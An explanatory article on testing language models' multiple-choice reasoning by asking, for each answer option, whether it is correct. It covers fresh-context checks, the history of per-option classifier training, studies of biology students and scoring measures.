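# Checking multiple-choice reasoning by asking whether each answer option is correct

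## Turning a multiple-choice question into yes-or-no checks

A multiple-choice question consists of a stem (the question text) and a short list of options. One option, the key, is marked as correct. The others are distractors, wrong answers that look plausible. Developers of large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) test their models on benchmarks, which are often collections of hundreds or thousands of such questions, and report how often the model picks the key. Per-option checking gets more information from the same questions by asking the model, for each option, whether it is correct. A model that has worked the problem out should say yes to the key and no to every distractor.

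*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army adopted it for intelligence testing in 1917, and scoring machines later helped it spread to schools and college admissions. Benchmarks use it for much the same reason, which is that grading is exact and costs almost nothing, since it only requires checking whether the chosen option matches the answer key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a correct free-text answer can take many forms, so a person or a program has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing.

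Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but guessing inflates the scores. A model that knows nothing and guesses among k options will still be right 1/k of the time, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A model that knows the answer to 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest will score about 70%. The model also only picks among the options given, so its answer doesn't show how it judged the others.

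### A worked example

Take this question:

> Every red box in the room is heavy. Box X is in the room and is not heavy. Which must be true?
>
> A. X is not red.
> B. X is red.
> C. Every heavy box in the room is red.
> D. No box in the room is red.

The correct answer is A. If X were red, it would be heavy, and X is not heavy. One imagined room rules out the other three options. It contains X, which is blue and light, a heavy red box and a heavy green box. Both premises hold in that room, but X is not red, one heavy box is green, and one box is red. B, C and D are therefore all false there, so none of them follows from the premises.

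A per-option check repeats the premises and then asks about only one option. The check for option C would read: "Every red box in the room is heavy. Box X is in the room and is not heavy. Must it be true that every heavy box in the room is red? Answer yes or no." The table shows the question at the end of each check, the correct answer, and the answers of an imaginary model with a flaw in its logic.

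| Option | Check | Correct answer | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Must it be true that X is not red? | yes | yes |
| B | Must it be true that X is red? | no | no |
| C | Must it be true that every heavy box in the room is red? | no | **yes** |
| D | Must it be true that no box in the room is red? | no | no |

The flawed model picks A on the ordinary question and gets full marks. It also answers yes to C, which is the converse error of treating "every red box is heavy" as if it also meant "every heavy box is red". This misreading does not change the pick, because A follows on either reading. If red and heavy always went together, a box that is not heavy still could not be red. But C also follows on the wrong reading, so the model has two answers that look correct and happens to choose the one on the answer sheet. Scores based on picks therefore cannot distinguish this model from one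 that reads the premise properly.

### Choices in building the checks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, took questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many academic subjects, and from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark. They wrote one true-or-false question for each option, expecting "Yes" for the correct option and "No" for the rest. Converting questions this way leaves several decisions open, and they affect what the checks measure.

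One is whether to show the model the other options while it judges this one. The check on C above hides them. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes an existing method that also does this, called "cloze" scoring. The tester attaches each option to the question on its own and measures the probability the model assigns to it, so the order of the options cannot matter. Hiding the other options also prevents the model from answering no to C merely because A is plainly right and such questions have one answer.

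Showing a model the whole question can lead it to answer the wrong one. Benchmark questions often end with an instruction such as "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D", and if the tester pastes that in, the model may follow it and answer the pasted question before the yes-or-no one. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documented this problem in a common software routine that shows a model a question with a proposed answer and reads off the probability of the word "True". On 500 MMLU questions, three sizes of the open model Qwen3 gave an answer letter the highest probability on 387, 496 and 500 questions. Some of those letters may have been labels for the true-or-false choice, which the routine wrote as (A) and (B), but 179, 215 and 129 were C or D, which only the pasted question offered. When the researchers deleted the pasted question's closing instruction,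 the counts fell to 0, 0 and 3. The problem mostly affects testers who read the first word of the reply. In a related experiment that let the same three models keep writing, they nearly always reached the second question after answering the first. Deleting the instruction is simple, so testers have little reason to leave it in.

Asking "Is this statement true?" does not work for the box question, because the premises don't establish whether every heavy box in the room is red. A model that replies "that cannot be determined" has reasoned correctly but has not given a usable answer. The check has to keep the word "must". The same wording can also fail for questions about causes, since "ice is colder than the water around it" may well be true but is the wrong answer to "why does ice float?". Asking whether the option is the correct answer to the question avoids both problems, though it makes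 the prompt longer. Negated forms are best avoided, since accuracy in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) stayed within about four points across affirmative phrasings but ranged from 29.2% to 58.4% across negated ones.

### Same conversation or a fresh one

The most important decision is where to run the checks. The tester can run them in the conversation where the model has just picked an answer, or open a new conversation for each check so that the model cannot see its pick. A check run in a new conversation is a fresh-context check.

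When the yes-or-no questions come in the same conversation as the original question, the model's input includes its earlier pick. After answering "A", the model can answer yes to A and no to B, C and D just by matching what it already wrote. The pattern would be perfect even if the model had not reasoned about boxes, so the check tests whether the model sticks to its earlier answer.

Experiments show that models have a strong tendency to keep an answer when they can see that they gave it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then let them change their answer, sometimes after giving them advice that supposedly came from another model. Averaged over the kinds of advice, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first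 choice and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had hidden it. With its first choice visible and no advice, the situation closest to a same-conversation check, it never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed a similar bias.

Copying explains only part of this, because the model also reconsiders the question. In a further experiment, the model had to pick which of two numbers was even, which it could do without error, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time. A visible answer therefore presumably influences the model most when it is unsure, which is when a check would be useful.

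Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3.5-27B on difficult four-option questions. When the model's first answer was wrong, a one-line note naming the right option corrected 80% of the errors if the prompt left out the first attempt, but 23% if it included the model's reasoning and answer. On questions the model had got right, including its earlier solution also protected it from misleading notes, whether Ni presented the solution as the model's own or as another participant's. Ownership may therefore matter less than the word "loyalty" suggests, since a worked solution in the prompt is enough to keep the model to that answer.

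Hiding the pick is not enough, because the checks can also influence each other. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or a "No" in a model's earlier turn and measured the effect on its answer to a different question about the same thing ("Is chess a sport?", then "Is chess a game?"). The first answer shifted the second in all 22 open models, but the direction varied unpredictably. The share of question pairs in which a "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely ranged from 12% to 100% across models. These were short questions of classification and opinion, with answers that Armstrong inserted, so the size of the effect on exam questions is unknown. Still, a tester who runs all four box checks in one conversation cannot tell whether the "no" to D reflects the premises or the earlier "yes" to A, so each check needs its own conversation. A four-option question then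 takes five conversations instead of one, counting the one in which the model picks its answer.

The reasoning behind this separation goes back at least to 2023, when Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft an answer, write questions to verify it, and answer those questions in separate prompts that did not contain the draft. Leaving out the draft keeps the model from copying its errors, and using separate prompts keeps one verification answer from influencing the next. The gain over doing everything in a single prompt was small. With Llama 65B, a combined measure of precision and completeness rose from 0.46 to 0.48 on a set of questions with several correct answers each. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) provided stronger support for the idea in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They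 found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended wrong answers with false claims, but that ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

However, the same network, with the same gaps, answers both times, so a fresh context does not provide an independent opinion. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports on six models that judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, in fresh contexts and without knowing which model had produced each answer. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. If a model picks C on the box question and then says yes to C in a new conversation, the second response therefore adds little evidence that C is correct.

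### Which questions convert

A question like "Which must be true?" is easy to convert into yes-or-no checks because whether each option is correct doesn't depend on the other options. The same is true of most arithmetic questions and most simple factual questions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) recommends, for other reasons, that benchmark authors write stems that don't refer to the options, and such stems are usually easy to convert.

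Questions such as "Which best explains the event?" convert badly to yes-or-no checks, or not at all, because a distractor can be a fair explanation without being the best one. If the check asks whether a distractor explains the event, the right answer may be yes. If it asks whether an option is the best explanation but hides the others, the model has nothing to compare it with. Showing the other options turns the check back into the original question with a yes-or-no ending. Sentence-completion benchmarks have this problem throughout. In one item, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. A distractor in which she smiles with someone as the music plays is less likely, but hardly false.

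Near-synonyms cause a less obvious version of the problem. One question in CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, is about what a woman got from helping at a senior center. The keyed answer is "happiness", and one of the distractors is "satisfaction". "Happiness" is defensible when only one option can be picked, but there is no good reason to answer no to "Is satisfaction a correct answer?"

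Some options refer to other options. "None of the above" means nothing by itself, and Wang and colleagues leave such options out when they write their true-or-false questions. This loses little, since a model that answers no to every other option has in effect chosen "none of the above". But when that is the correct answer, the tester has to count no as the right response to every remaining option. "All of the above" is a bigger problem because it makes several options correct, so answering yes to each of them is not an error. Balepur and colleagues note that exam-writing guides discourage it. An option such as "both A and C" can be kept if the tester writes out what it refers to. Much of this sorting and rewriting can be automated for large benchmarks, though somebody still has to decide which questions belong in the test.

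### The origin in trained classifiers

Per-option decisions entered this field as a way of training models, before anyone used them to question a chatbot. Around 2020 the usual system for multiple-choice questions was a text-reading network of a few hundred million parameters, such as RoBERTa. For each option i it produced a score $s_i$, and a function called softmax turned the scores into shares that sum to one:

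$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Training minimised $-\log q_c$ to raise the key's share, $q_c$. This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The network therefore only has to learn whether an option is better than the other options, not whether it is good in itself.

In *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020) objected to training a model to choose one of k options. They argued that this requires the model to learn only enough to tell the correct answer from the particular distractors beside it. They proposed training it to make k separate decisions instead, each on whether a given option is correct. As evidence, they replaced a distractor with the text of the question, which is an absurd answer but shares all its words with the question. On QASC, a set of school science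 questions with eight options, the standard system's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 7.9%.

Training on separate decisions helped unevenly. Under the same trick, accuracy on the reading-comprehension benchmark RACE was 75.1%, compared with 45.8% for the standard system, but accuracy on QASC was still only 11.1%. Ordinary accuracy fell by one to three points. The change alone also did not make the network rely on the question. With the question deleted, it still answered 60.0% of the RACE items correctly, compared with 62.8% before. That figure dropped to 12.4% only when Shah and colleagues added training examples with missing or swapped parts and labelled them as wrong.

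Two years later Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, tested the idea much more widely, apparently without knowing of the earlier proposal. Their classifier gives each option its own probability $p_i$ of being correct, and training minimises

$$-\log p_c - \sum_{i \neq c} \log (1 - p_i)$$

where c is again the key. Every distractor now has a term to itself. Suppose the classifier gives A in the box question a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.8. The pick is right, but C alone adds about 1.6 to the loss, and training will work to bring it down. With both RoBERTa and a stronger network, DeBERTa, the new method beat softmax training on most of the benchmarks. It lost where the options were nearly identical in wording, and Ghosal and colleagues suspect that a direct comparison picks up small differences which separate judgements miss.

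They also counted how often the DeBERTa classifier judged every option correctly, answering yes to the key and no to every distractor. The table lists some of those counts next to the share of questions on which the classifier picked the key.

| Benchmark | Options | Pick is the key | Whole pattern right | Accepted every option | Rejected every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 4 | 95.47% | 79.06% | 0.01% | 15.63% |
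| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 83.34% | 52.66% | 0.08% | 17.69% |
| QASC | 8 | 75.33% | 43.09% | 0.00% | 37.37% |
| PIQA (practical know-how) | 2 | 86.07% | 51.09% | 25.63% | 19.37% |

The classifier's usual failure was to reject every option. In most of these benchmarks, it saw several wrong options in training for every correct one, so "no" was the safer answer. The exception was PIQA, where the two options often differ by a word or two (for example, putting basil or lavender plants in the kitchen to keep flies out of the house). The classifier said yes to both on a quarter of PIQA questions. On the other benchmarks that Ghosal and colleagues tried, it accepted every option on at most 6.53% of questions. The accuracy figures in their main results don't reflect these errors, because the classifier's pick was the option with the highest probability, so a question could still count as solved when it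 had accepted both answers.

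## Why rejecting the wrong options is part of solving the question

When a classifier accepts both answers to a PIQA question but gives the right one a higher probability, whether it has solved the question depends on whether solving means only choosing the right answer or knowing which answers are right. Per-option checks rely on the second, stricter view, which needs defending because people often find the right answer in an exam without giving the other options much thought.

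### Rejecting, eliminating and explaining

A solver can reject, eliminate or explain a wrong option. Rejecting it means judging that it is not the correct answer. Eliminating it means using that judgement to choose an answer, as a student does when crossing out three options and taking the fourth. Explaining it means saying why it is wrong.

On the box question, a solver rejects option C ("every heavy box in the room is red") by answering no when asked whether it is correct. The solver eliminates C if that "no" helps it choose A ("X is not red"). It explains why C is wrong by saying, for example, that the room could also contain a heavy green box. A solver can do one of these without the others. A student who works out A directly may reject C only when a teacher asks about it, so the rejection played no part in choosing A. Another student may cross out C because options with "every" are usually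 wrong, and so eliminate it without understanding the boxes.

Per-option checks test only whether a model rejects a wrong option, not why. Suppose a model correctly answers A. It passes the check on C by saying that C is incorrect, even if it chose A without ruling out C and would give a bad reason for rejecting it. Asking for the reason is a separate and harder test.

### The argument

The case for counting rejection as part of solving has two premises and a conclusion:

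1. The question has exactly one correct option.
2. A solver who judges that A is that option is committed to rejecting B, C and D.
3. So a solver who picks A and also accepts C either contradicts itself or picked A only as the best of the four.

A solver is "committed" here to whatever follows from a judgement it makes, whether or not the solver has thought about it. For example, someone who believes that a parcel weighs exactly two kilos is committed to denying that it weighs three.

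A solver can avoid the contradiction if it never judged A to be the one correct option. It may only have found A somewhat more convincing than C. The softmax classifiers of 2020 were designed to work this way. Comparing options like this can produce excellent benchmark results, but it gives the user no reason to trust the model when someone proposes C on its own.

### Trying the premises on the box question

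The box question meets the first premise, since only A follows from what it states. Many exam questions meet it less clearly. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) identified 15 questions that every model in the study got wrong, and found that some of them asked for the "BEST" statement, or in one case the best two, when none was objectively the correct one. The argument does not cover such questions, which are also hard to convert to yes-or-no checks.

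The second premise is less simple than it looks, because A excludes the other options to different degrees.

| Option | Can it be true together with A? | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| B. X is red. | No | A itself |
| C. Every heavy box in the room is red. | Yes | The rule that only one option is correct, or a possible heavy green box |
| D. No box in the room is red. | Yes, and it even implies A | The rule that only one option is correct, or a possible red box |

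A solver cannot coherently accept both A and B, whatever it knows about the exam. But A and C could both be true if the room contained only heavy red boxes and X, which is light and blue. A solver that has established A therefore needs another reason to reject C. It can rely on the rule that only one option is correct, which requires no further reasoning about the boxes, or it can work out that a heavy box need not be red.

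This matters for fresh-context checks that hide the other options. A prompt containing only the premises and C leaves out that C was one of four options and that only one of them follows. A model that makes the converse error can then answer yes to A in one conversation and yes to C in another. These answers conflict only under the added assumption that the question has a single correct option.

A wrong "yes" therefore points to a particular misreading, which is more specific than learning that the model contradicts itself. Asking "Is this the correct answer to the question?" partly brings back the rule that only one option is correct, because "the" suggests a single answer.

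### The solver who never looks at the distractors

A natural objection is that good solvers often ignore the wrong options. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023), a study of whether language models can identify wrong answers, mentions the question "What is 2+2*2?" with the options 4 and 6. A competent solver works out 6 and picks it without considering 4. If solving a question doesn't involve the wrong options, it seems odd to mark a solver down for what it would say about them.

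Working out that the answer is 6 commits the solver to rejecting 4, however little attention they paid to it. If asked about 4 afterwards, they should reject it immediately. A solver who has just calculated 6 and then accepts 4 has either made a slip or never trusted the calculation. So good solvers can still reject wrong options, even if the objection is right that they don't find the answer by eliminating them. In arithmetic, rejecting a wrong option even depends on deriving the right one. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger concede that it is very difficult to explain why 4 is wrong without knowing that the answer is 6, which is partly why they kept to science and everyday knowledge.

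The objection still holds when the right answer doesn't settle whether the distractor is true. Getting from the premises to "X is not red" takes one step, and that step doesn't show whether every heavy box is red. A solver asked about C has to reason further, and it could make a mistake there after deriving A flawlessly. Accepting C would still reveal a gap in its understanding, but the gap might be outside what the original question tests. In the box example the gap is closely related to the question, since A and C both depend on what "every red box is heavy" means. In a biology exam it can be less related. A student may know exactly how enzymes speed up reactions and believe something false about what happens to the enzyme afterwards. Marking that student's pick as poor reasoning would be unfair, although a teacher would want to know about the false belief.

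The objection also assumes that solvers derive the answer before they look at the options, which the format does not require. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* describes multiple choice as a test of telling a correct answer apart from the particular wrong ones listed, which is a different task from producing an answer. There is also some evidence that the options influence how language models reason. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on HiToM, a benchmark about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. With the options shown, the models often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for reasons to support one option or another. Removing the options improved their accuracy substantially. For Qwen3-8B without its reasoning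 mode, however, removing them lowered accuracy from 0.557 to 0.510.

Matching can also hide a faulty derivation. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) describes models that calculated a slightly wrong result but still chose the right option because it was close. This happened in only about 1% of the Gemma model's flawed outputs on multiple-choice questions. Per-option checks should catch some of these cases. A solver that calculates 798 can pick 800 as the nearest option, but it has no good reason to say yes when asked whether the answer is 800.

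### What biology students think of the other options

Correct picks can mislead teachers as well as AI developers. In *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018) measured how much misunderstanding a correct pick can hide. They wrote 36 exam questions for an introductory biology course, each with one true option and three false ones, and used every question in two formats with identical wording. Students picked one option in the multiple-choice format and marked each option as true or false in the multiple true-false format.

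The researchers made two versions of each exam and handed them out in alternating rows of the auditorium. Each version had half the questions in one format and half in the other, so every student worked in both formats but saw each question in only one. Of the 249 students enrolled, 194 agreed to the use of their results.

On average, 67% of students picked the correct answer when questions were multiple choice, but only 36% marked all four options correctly when each had to be judged true or false. For a question on how enzymes speed up reactions, 95% picked the correct answer in the multiple-choice format, but only 49% marked all four options correctly in the true-false format.

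| Option | Students who picked it | Students who marked it true |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 67% | 81% |
| Most popular distractor | 20% | 39% |
| Second most popular distractor | 9% | 31% |
| Least popular distractor | 4% | 23% |

The last row is perhaps the most useful for a teacher. Almost a quarter of students believed this distractor when they could say so, but it attracted only 4% of picks, so the picks alone would make the misconception look rare.

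Couch and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the students who pick the correct answer probably misjudge at least one other option. No student answered the same question both ways, so they estimated this by comparing two similar groups, assuming that students who marked all four options correctly would also have picked the correct answer.

Blind guessing could explain part of the gap, because a student who guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the key but only a 1 in 16 chance of marking all four options correctly. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is modest. If 56% of students knew everything about a question and the rest guessed blindly, 67% would pick the key, as observed. About 59% would then mark all four options correctly, far more than the 36% who did.

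Yes-bias is harder to rule out. Couch and colleagues cite a 1941 study in which students tended to mark "true" more often than "false", and a later one in which students tended to leave options blank when they only had to mark the true ones. To discourage both habits, they gave students in their own study practice and mixed in other true-false questions with two or three true options.

Because the number of true options varied, students in the true-false format could not assume that only one was true. A student who would pick A and also mark C as true was therefore wrong about biology without contradicting themselves. The study provides evidence that students who pick the correct option often hold false beliefs about the distractors, but not that those students were incoherent.

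Couch and colleagues also chose options that did not exclude one another, like A and C in the box question. They recommend ordinary multiple choice when accepting one option means the others must be wrong, as when students calculate what proportion of offspring will have a certain genotype. They also recommend it when the teacher wants students to compare several acceptable options, such as treatment plans.

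### Mastery, partial mastery and guessing

Brassil and Couch (2019), in *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking*, went back to the same 194 students and 36 questions to find out how students answer when they don't fully know the material. They fitted a statistical model that had to predict the answers in both formats from one shared set of quantities for each question. It sorts students into three groups:

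- Students with mastery judge all four options correctly.
- Students with partial mastery know that the key is true but also believe the most popular distractor.
- Students who use informed reasoning are certain about none of the options and go by how plausible each one seems.

Let m be the share of students with mastery and n the share of the remaining students who have partial mastery. Let p be the probability that a student using informed reasoning would mark the key as true, and q, r and s the same probability for the three distractors. Apart from a small tendency to mark exactly two options as true, which the full model also includes, the probability of marking all four options correctly is

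$$m + (1-m)(1-n)\,p(1-q)(1-r)(1-s)$$

and the probability of picking the key is

$$m + (1-m)n + (1-m)(1-n)\,\frac{p/(1-p)}{w}$$

where w adds up the odds of all four options: $p/(1-p)$ for the key, $q/(1-q)$ for the first distractor, and so on. Students with partial mastery all pick the key, so they count in full towards the multiple-choice score, but none of them marks all four options correctly.

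Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of students have mastery, none have partial mastery, and the rest find the key plausible with probability 0.6 and each distractor with probability 0.4. Then 60% of students pick the key, twice the share with mastery. About 39% mark all four options correctly, which is much closer to the 30% with mastery.

The real data showed the same pattern. The share of students who picked the key was well above estimated mastery, by an amount that varied a lot between questions. The share who marked all four options correctly tracked estimated mastery almost one to one. True-false answers also predicted multiple-choice results much better than the reverse. When Brassil and Couch used true-false answers to predict how many students would pick the key, the fitted line had a slope of 1.03 and an intercept of 0.002, where a perfect prediction would give 1 and 0. More tempting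 distractors would narrow the difference between the formats but not remove it. The multiple-choice score still overestimated mastery even when they made every distractor in their model as attractive as the key.

Random guessing described the students poorly. Replacing informed reasoning with blind guesses worsened the fit more than any other change the researchers tried, and adding guessers as an extra group did not improve the fit enough to justify keeping that group. Partial mastery mattered much for only about seven of the 36 questions. Most students without mastery seem to have had some idea about each option, rather than one clear misconception alongside the right answer.

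The close match between full true-false answers and mastery deserves some caution because no separate test measured mastery. The model inferred it from the same answers and defined it as being right about all four options, so a format that asks about all four was bound to match it closely. The result on guessing doesn't have this weakness, since a model that included blind guessers could have fitted the data better but did not.

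The study's supplement also has some evidence that students eliminate options. Brassil and Couch compared two formulas for how students using informed reasoning pick an option. In the first, the chance of picking an option depends only on its share of the total plausibility. The second, given above, also includes how likely the student is to consider the other options false. The second formula fit better, scoring 18,520.7 against 18,745.1 on a scale where lower is better. We would expect this if rejecting some options helped students choose another. But the formula describes how often students give each answer, so it can't establish that they crossed options out before choosing.

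Wrong options are also informative about language models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) fitted a related type of statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. Recording which wrong option a model preferred, rather than only whether it was right or wrong, roughly doubled the information each question gave about the model's ability. Wrong answers alone ranked the models almost the same way as the full data, with a rank correlation of 0.943. These results suggest that a model's preferences among wrong options aren't just noise, though they don't show which of those options it would accept if each were presented on its own.

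### Asking a model for the wrong option

If a question has two options and exactly one is correct, a solver who can name the right option can also name the wrong one. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger tested whether this holds for language models. They took 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, Social IQa (everyday social situations), and ARC and OpenBookQA (both school science). They removed wrong options at random until each question had two options. One prompt asked the model for the correct answer and a separate prompt asked for the incorrect one, each with ten solved examples. They ran both prompts with and without chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

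They tested seven models from 2023: GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Falcon. On every benchmark, every model was less accurate at naming the wrong option than the right one, although a few of the differences were small enough to be chance. These are some of the results on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Naming the right option | Naming the wrong option | Right option, with chain-of-thought | Wrong option, with chain-of-thought |
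|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 85.8% | 26.6% | 86.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.0% | 84.6% | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Falcon 180B | 92.4% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0% | 77.8% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

Llama 2 13B's score of 26.6% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so ignorance alone can't explain it. The model must have had a good idea of which option was right and then named that option when the prompt asked for the wrong one. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger also think the smaller models misunderstood the task. For these models, the result reflects their ability to follow an unusual instruction more than their ability to judge the options.

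The larger models clearly understood the instruction most of the time, but their two sets of answers still conflicted. GPT-3.5's choice of the right option agreed with its choice of the wrong one on 72.3% to 86.6% of questions, depending on the benchmark and the prompt. Asking it for the right option twice produced matching answers on 95.2% to 98.2% of questions, so random variation between runs explains only a small part of the conflict.

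Most of the disagreements occurred because GPT-3.5 was worse at naming the incorrect option than the correct one. On CommonsenseQA with chain-of-thought, the accuracy and agreement figures imply that it got about 11% of questions right only when looking for the correct option, and about 3% right only when looking for the incorrect one. In that 3%, the model had information that it didn't use when looking for the correct option.

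The researchers also read 50 of the failed explanations. In most, the model either made a reasoning error or argued for an option it was supposed to argue against. The second mistake was common when the question already contained a "not", as in "What would Grace not do?", because the model then had to handle a double negation. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger suspect that training data is part of the cause, because explanations of exam answers usually justify the right option and seldom discuss the wrong ones. Errors also accumulated when Llama 2 models started with all of a question's options and removed one at a time, so their accuracy fell with each removal.

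These results support the view that a model can pick the correct option and still misjudge the other one. However, "Which option is incorrect?" is harder than a per-option check because the model has to pick a wrong option instead of the right one, and models are much less reliable when a question is negated. A per-option check such as "Is C the correct answer?" contains no negation, even when the right reply is no. A model could therefore fail the test that Balepur, Palta and Rudinger used and still pass every per-option check.

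### Later tests

*Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that helps separate poor judgement of the options from trouble with the instruction. The researchers used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, and read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the option letters. In one condition, the prompt asked for an incorrect option, and the researchers repeatedly removed the option the model chose until one was left. Gemma 3 12B scored 12.3% this way and 43.0% when it answered directly. Qwen2.5 14B scored 28.8% by elimination and 50.0% directly.

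Part of that loss comes from the procedure. If a model removes nine options one at a time and is right 95% of the time at each step, the correct answer remains in only 63% of cases. But Zhu and colleagues also tried elimination by asking for the correct answer, dropping the options with below-average scores and asking again. Accuracy rose to 45.5% for Gemma and 53.6% for Qwen. The models' ordinary preferences thus contained useful information about which options were wrong, and asking for an incorrect option was a bad way to get it.

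*Exclusion of Thought* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar procedure into a prompting method that removes unlikely options until the model is confident enough in one of the rest. The method raised the accuracy of six small models on five benchmarks by 0.2 to 4.2 points. The examples in the prompt include no numerical questions because exclusion did not help with them, which fits the observation that people solve such questions by calculating.

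Looking for the wrong options doesn't always lower accuracy. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, asked Qwen2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B for either the correct options or the incorrect ones, on a selection of MMLU subjects and on a Chinese medical exam. Accuracy under the two instructions differed by less than three points in all four comparisons, and GLM-4 did slightly better on MMLU when it looked for incorrect options. But similar accuracy doesn't mean that a model's judgements are consistent. Of the questions that a model answered correctly under at least one instruction, it answered only 73% to 79% correctly under both. Qwen answered about 18% of all the MMLU questions correctly under one instruction but not the other. Other changes of wording would presumably shift some answers too, so elimination may not account for the whole 18%.

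None of these tests involved the large reasoning models that now lead most benchmarks, and the two-option experiment does not seem to have been repeated with them. The closest substitute is *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams that includes negatively phrased questions. All the models did significantly worse on these than on affirmative questions, and the drop was especially large for reasoning models. The researchers call this counterintuitive, but small models may have dropped less because they started close to chance and had little accuracy to lose. They scored at about chance level on the negative questions. The negative questions may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to the negation.

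Reasoning models sometimes rule out options without being told to. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave models the options of ARC questions without the questions, then sorted 180 reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B by strategy. Discarding inaccurate options was one of five strategies they found. In one trace, the model dismissed a food chain because spiders eat insects, not grass. Written reasoning may not accurately show how a model reached its answer, although these traces passed several checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted the model's pick from the trace more than 90% of the time. A trace also covers only the options the model discussed, so if a model derives A and stops, a tester still has to ask whether it would also accept C.

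## Scoring the checks

Suppose a tester runs per-option checks on 100 four-option questions. This produces 400 yes-or-no answers, 100 about keys and 300 about distractors, plus the model's 100 picks. The tester can summarise them with five measures:

- The acceptance rate is the share of keys to which the model says yes.
- The rejection rate is the share of distractors to which it says no.
- Mean accuracy per check is the share of all 400 answers that are right.
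- The full-pattern rate is the share of questions on which the model says yes to the key and no to every distractor.
- Agreement between pick and checks is the share of questions on which the model says yes to its own pick and no to everything else, whether or not the pick is right.

The flawed model in the box example got three of the four checks right. Because it accepted C as well as A, it failed the full pattern and its checks did not agree with its pick.

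A model that accepts every option has a perfect acceptance rate, and one that rejects every option has a perfect rejection rate, so neither rate means much alone. Wang and colleagues report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect options. Mean accuracy combines the two, but it mostly reflects rejection because incorrect options outnumber correct ones by three to one. The full-pattern rate is harder to inflate, but it treats a question with one wrong check the same as a question with four. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy benchmark, makes the same criticism of all-or-nothing scoring for questions with several correct options. Agreement ignores the answer key, so a model that picks C, accepts C and rejects the rest gets full marks even if C is wrong.

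Testers also have to say which questions they counted. Suppose a model picks the key on 90 of 100 questions and gets the full pattern on 60 of those 90 and on none of the others. Its full-pattern rate is 60% over all questions and 67% over the questions it picked correctly. The second figure better measures how often a correct pick hides a failed check, but it leaves out the questions that were hardest for the model. Wang and colleagues ran their checks only on questions that the models had already picked correctly and consistently, so their rates can't be compared with rates over a whole benchmark.

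### What guessing scores

Education researchers call the average result of blind guessing the "expected chance score", which Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, analyse for exam questions with one answer. For per-option checks it depends heavily on the measure and on how the model guesses. These are the scores with four options:

| Strategy | Acceptance | Rejection | Mean accuracy | Full pattern |
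|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Always no | 0% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Coin flip for each option | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% (1/16) |
| Yes to one random option, no to the rest | 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% (1/4) |

Always saying no scores 75% per check, the same as the flawed model scored on the box question after working out the right answer. With ten options, it would score 90%. Using "balanced accuracy", the average of the acceptance and rejection rates, lowers every strategy in the table to 50%.

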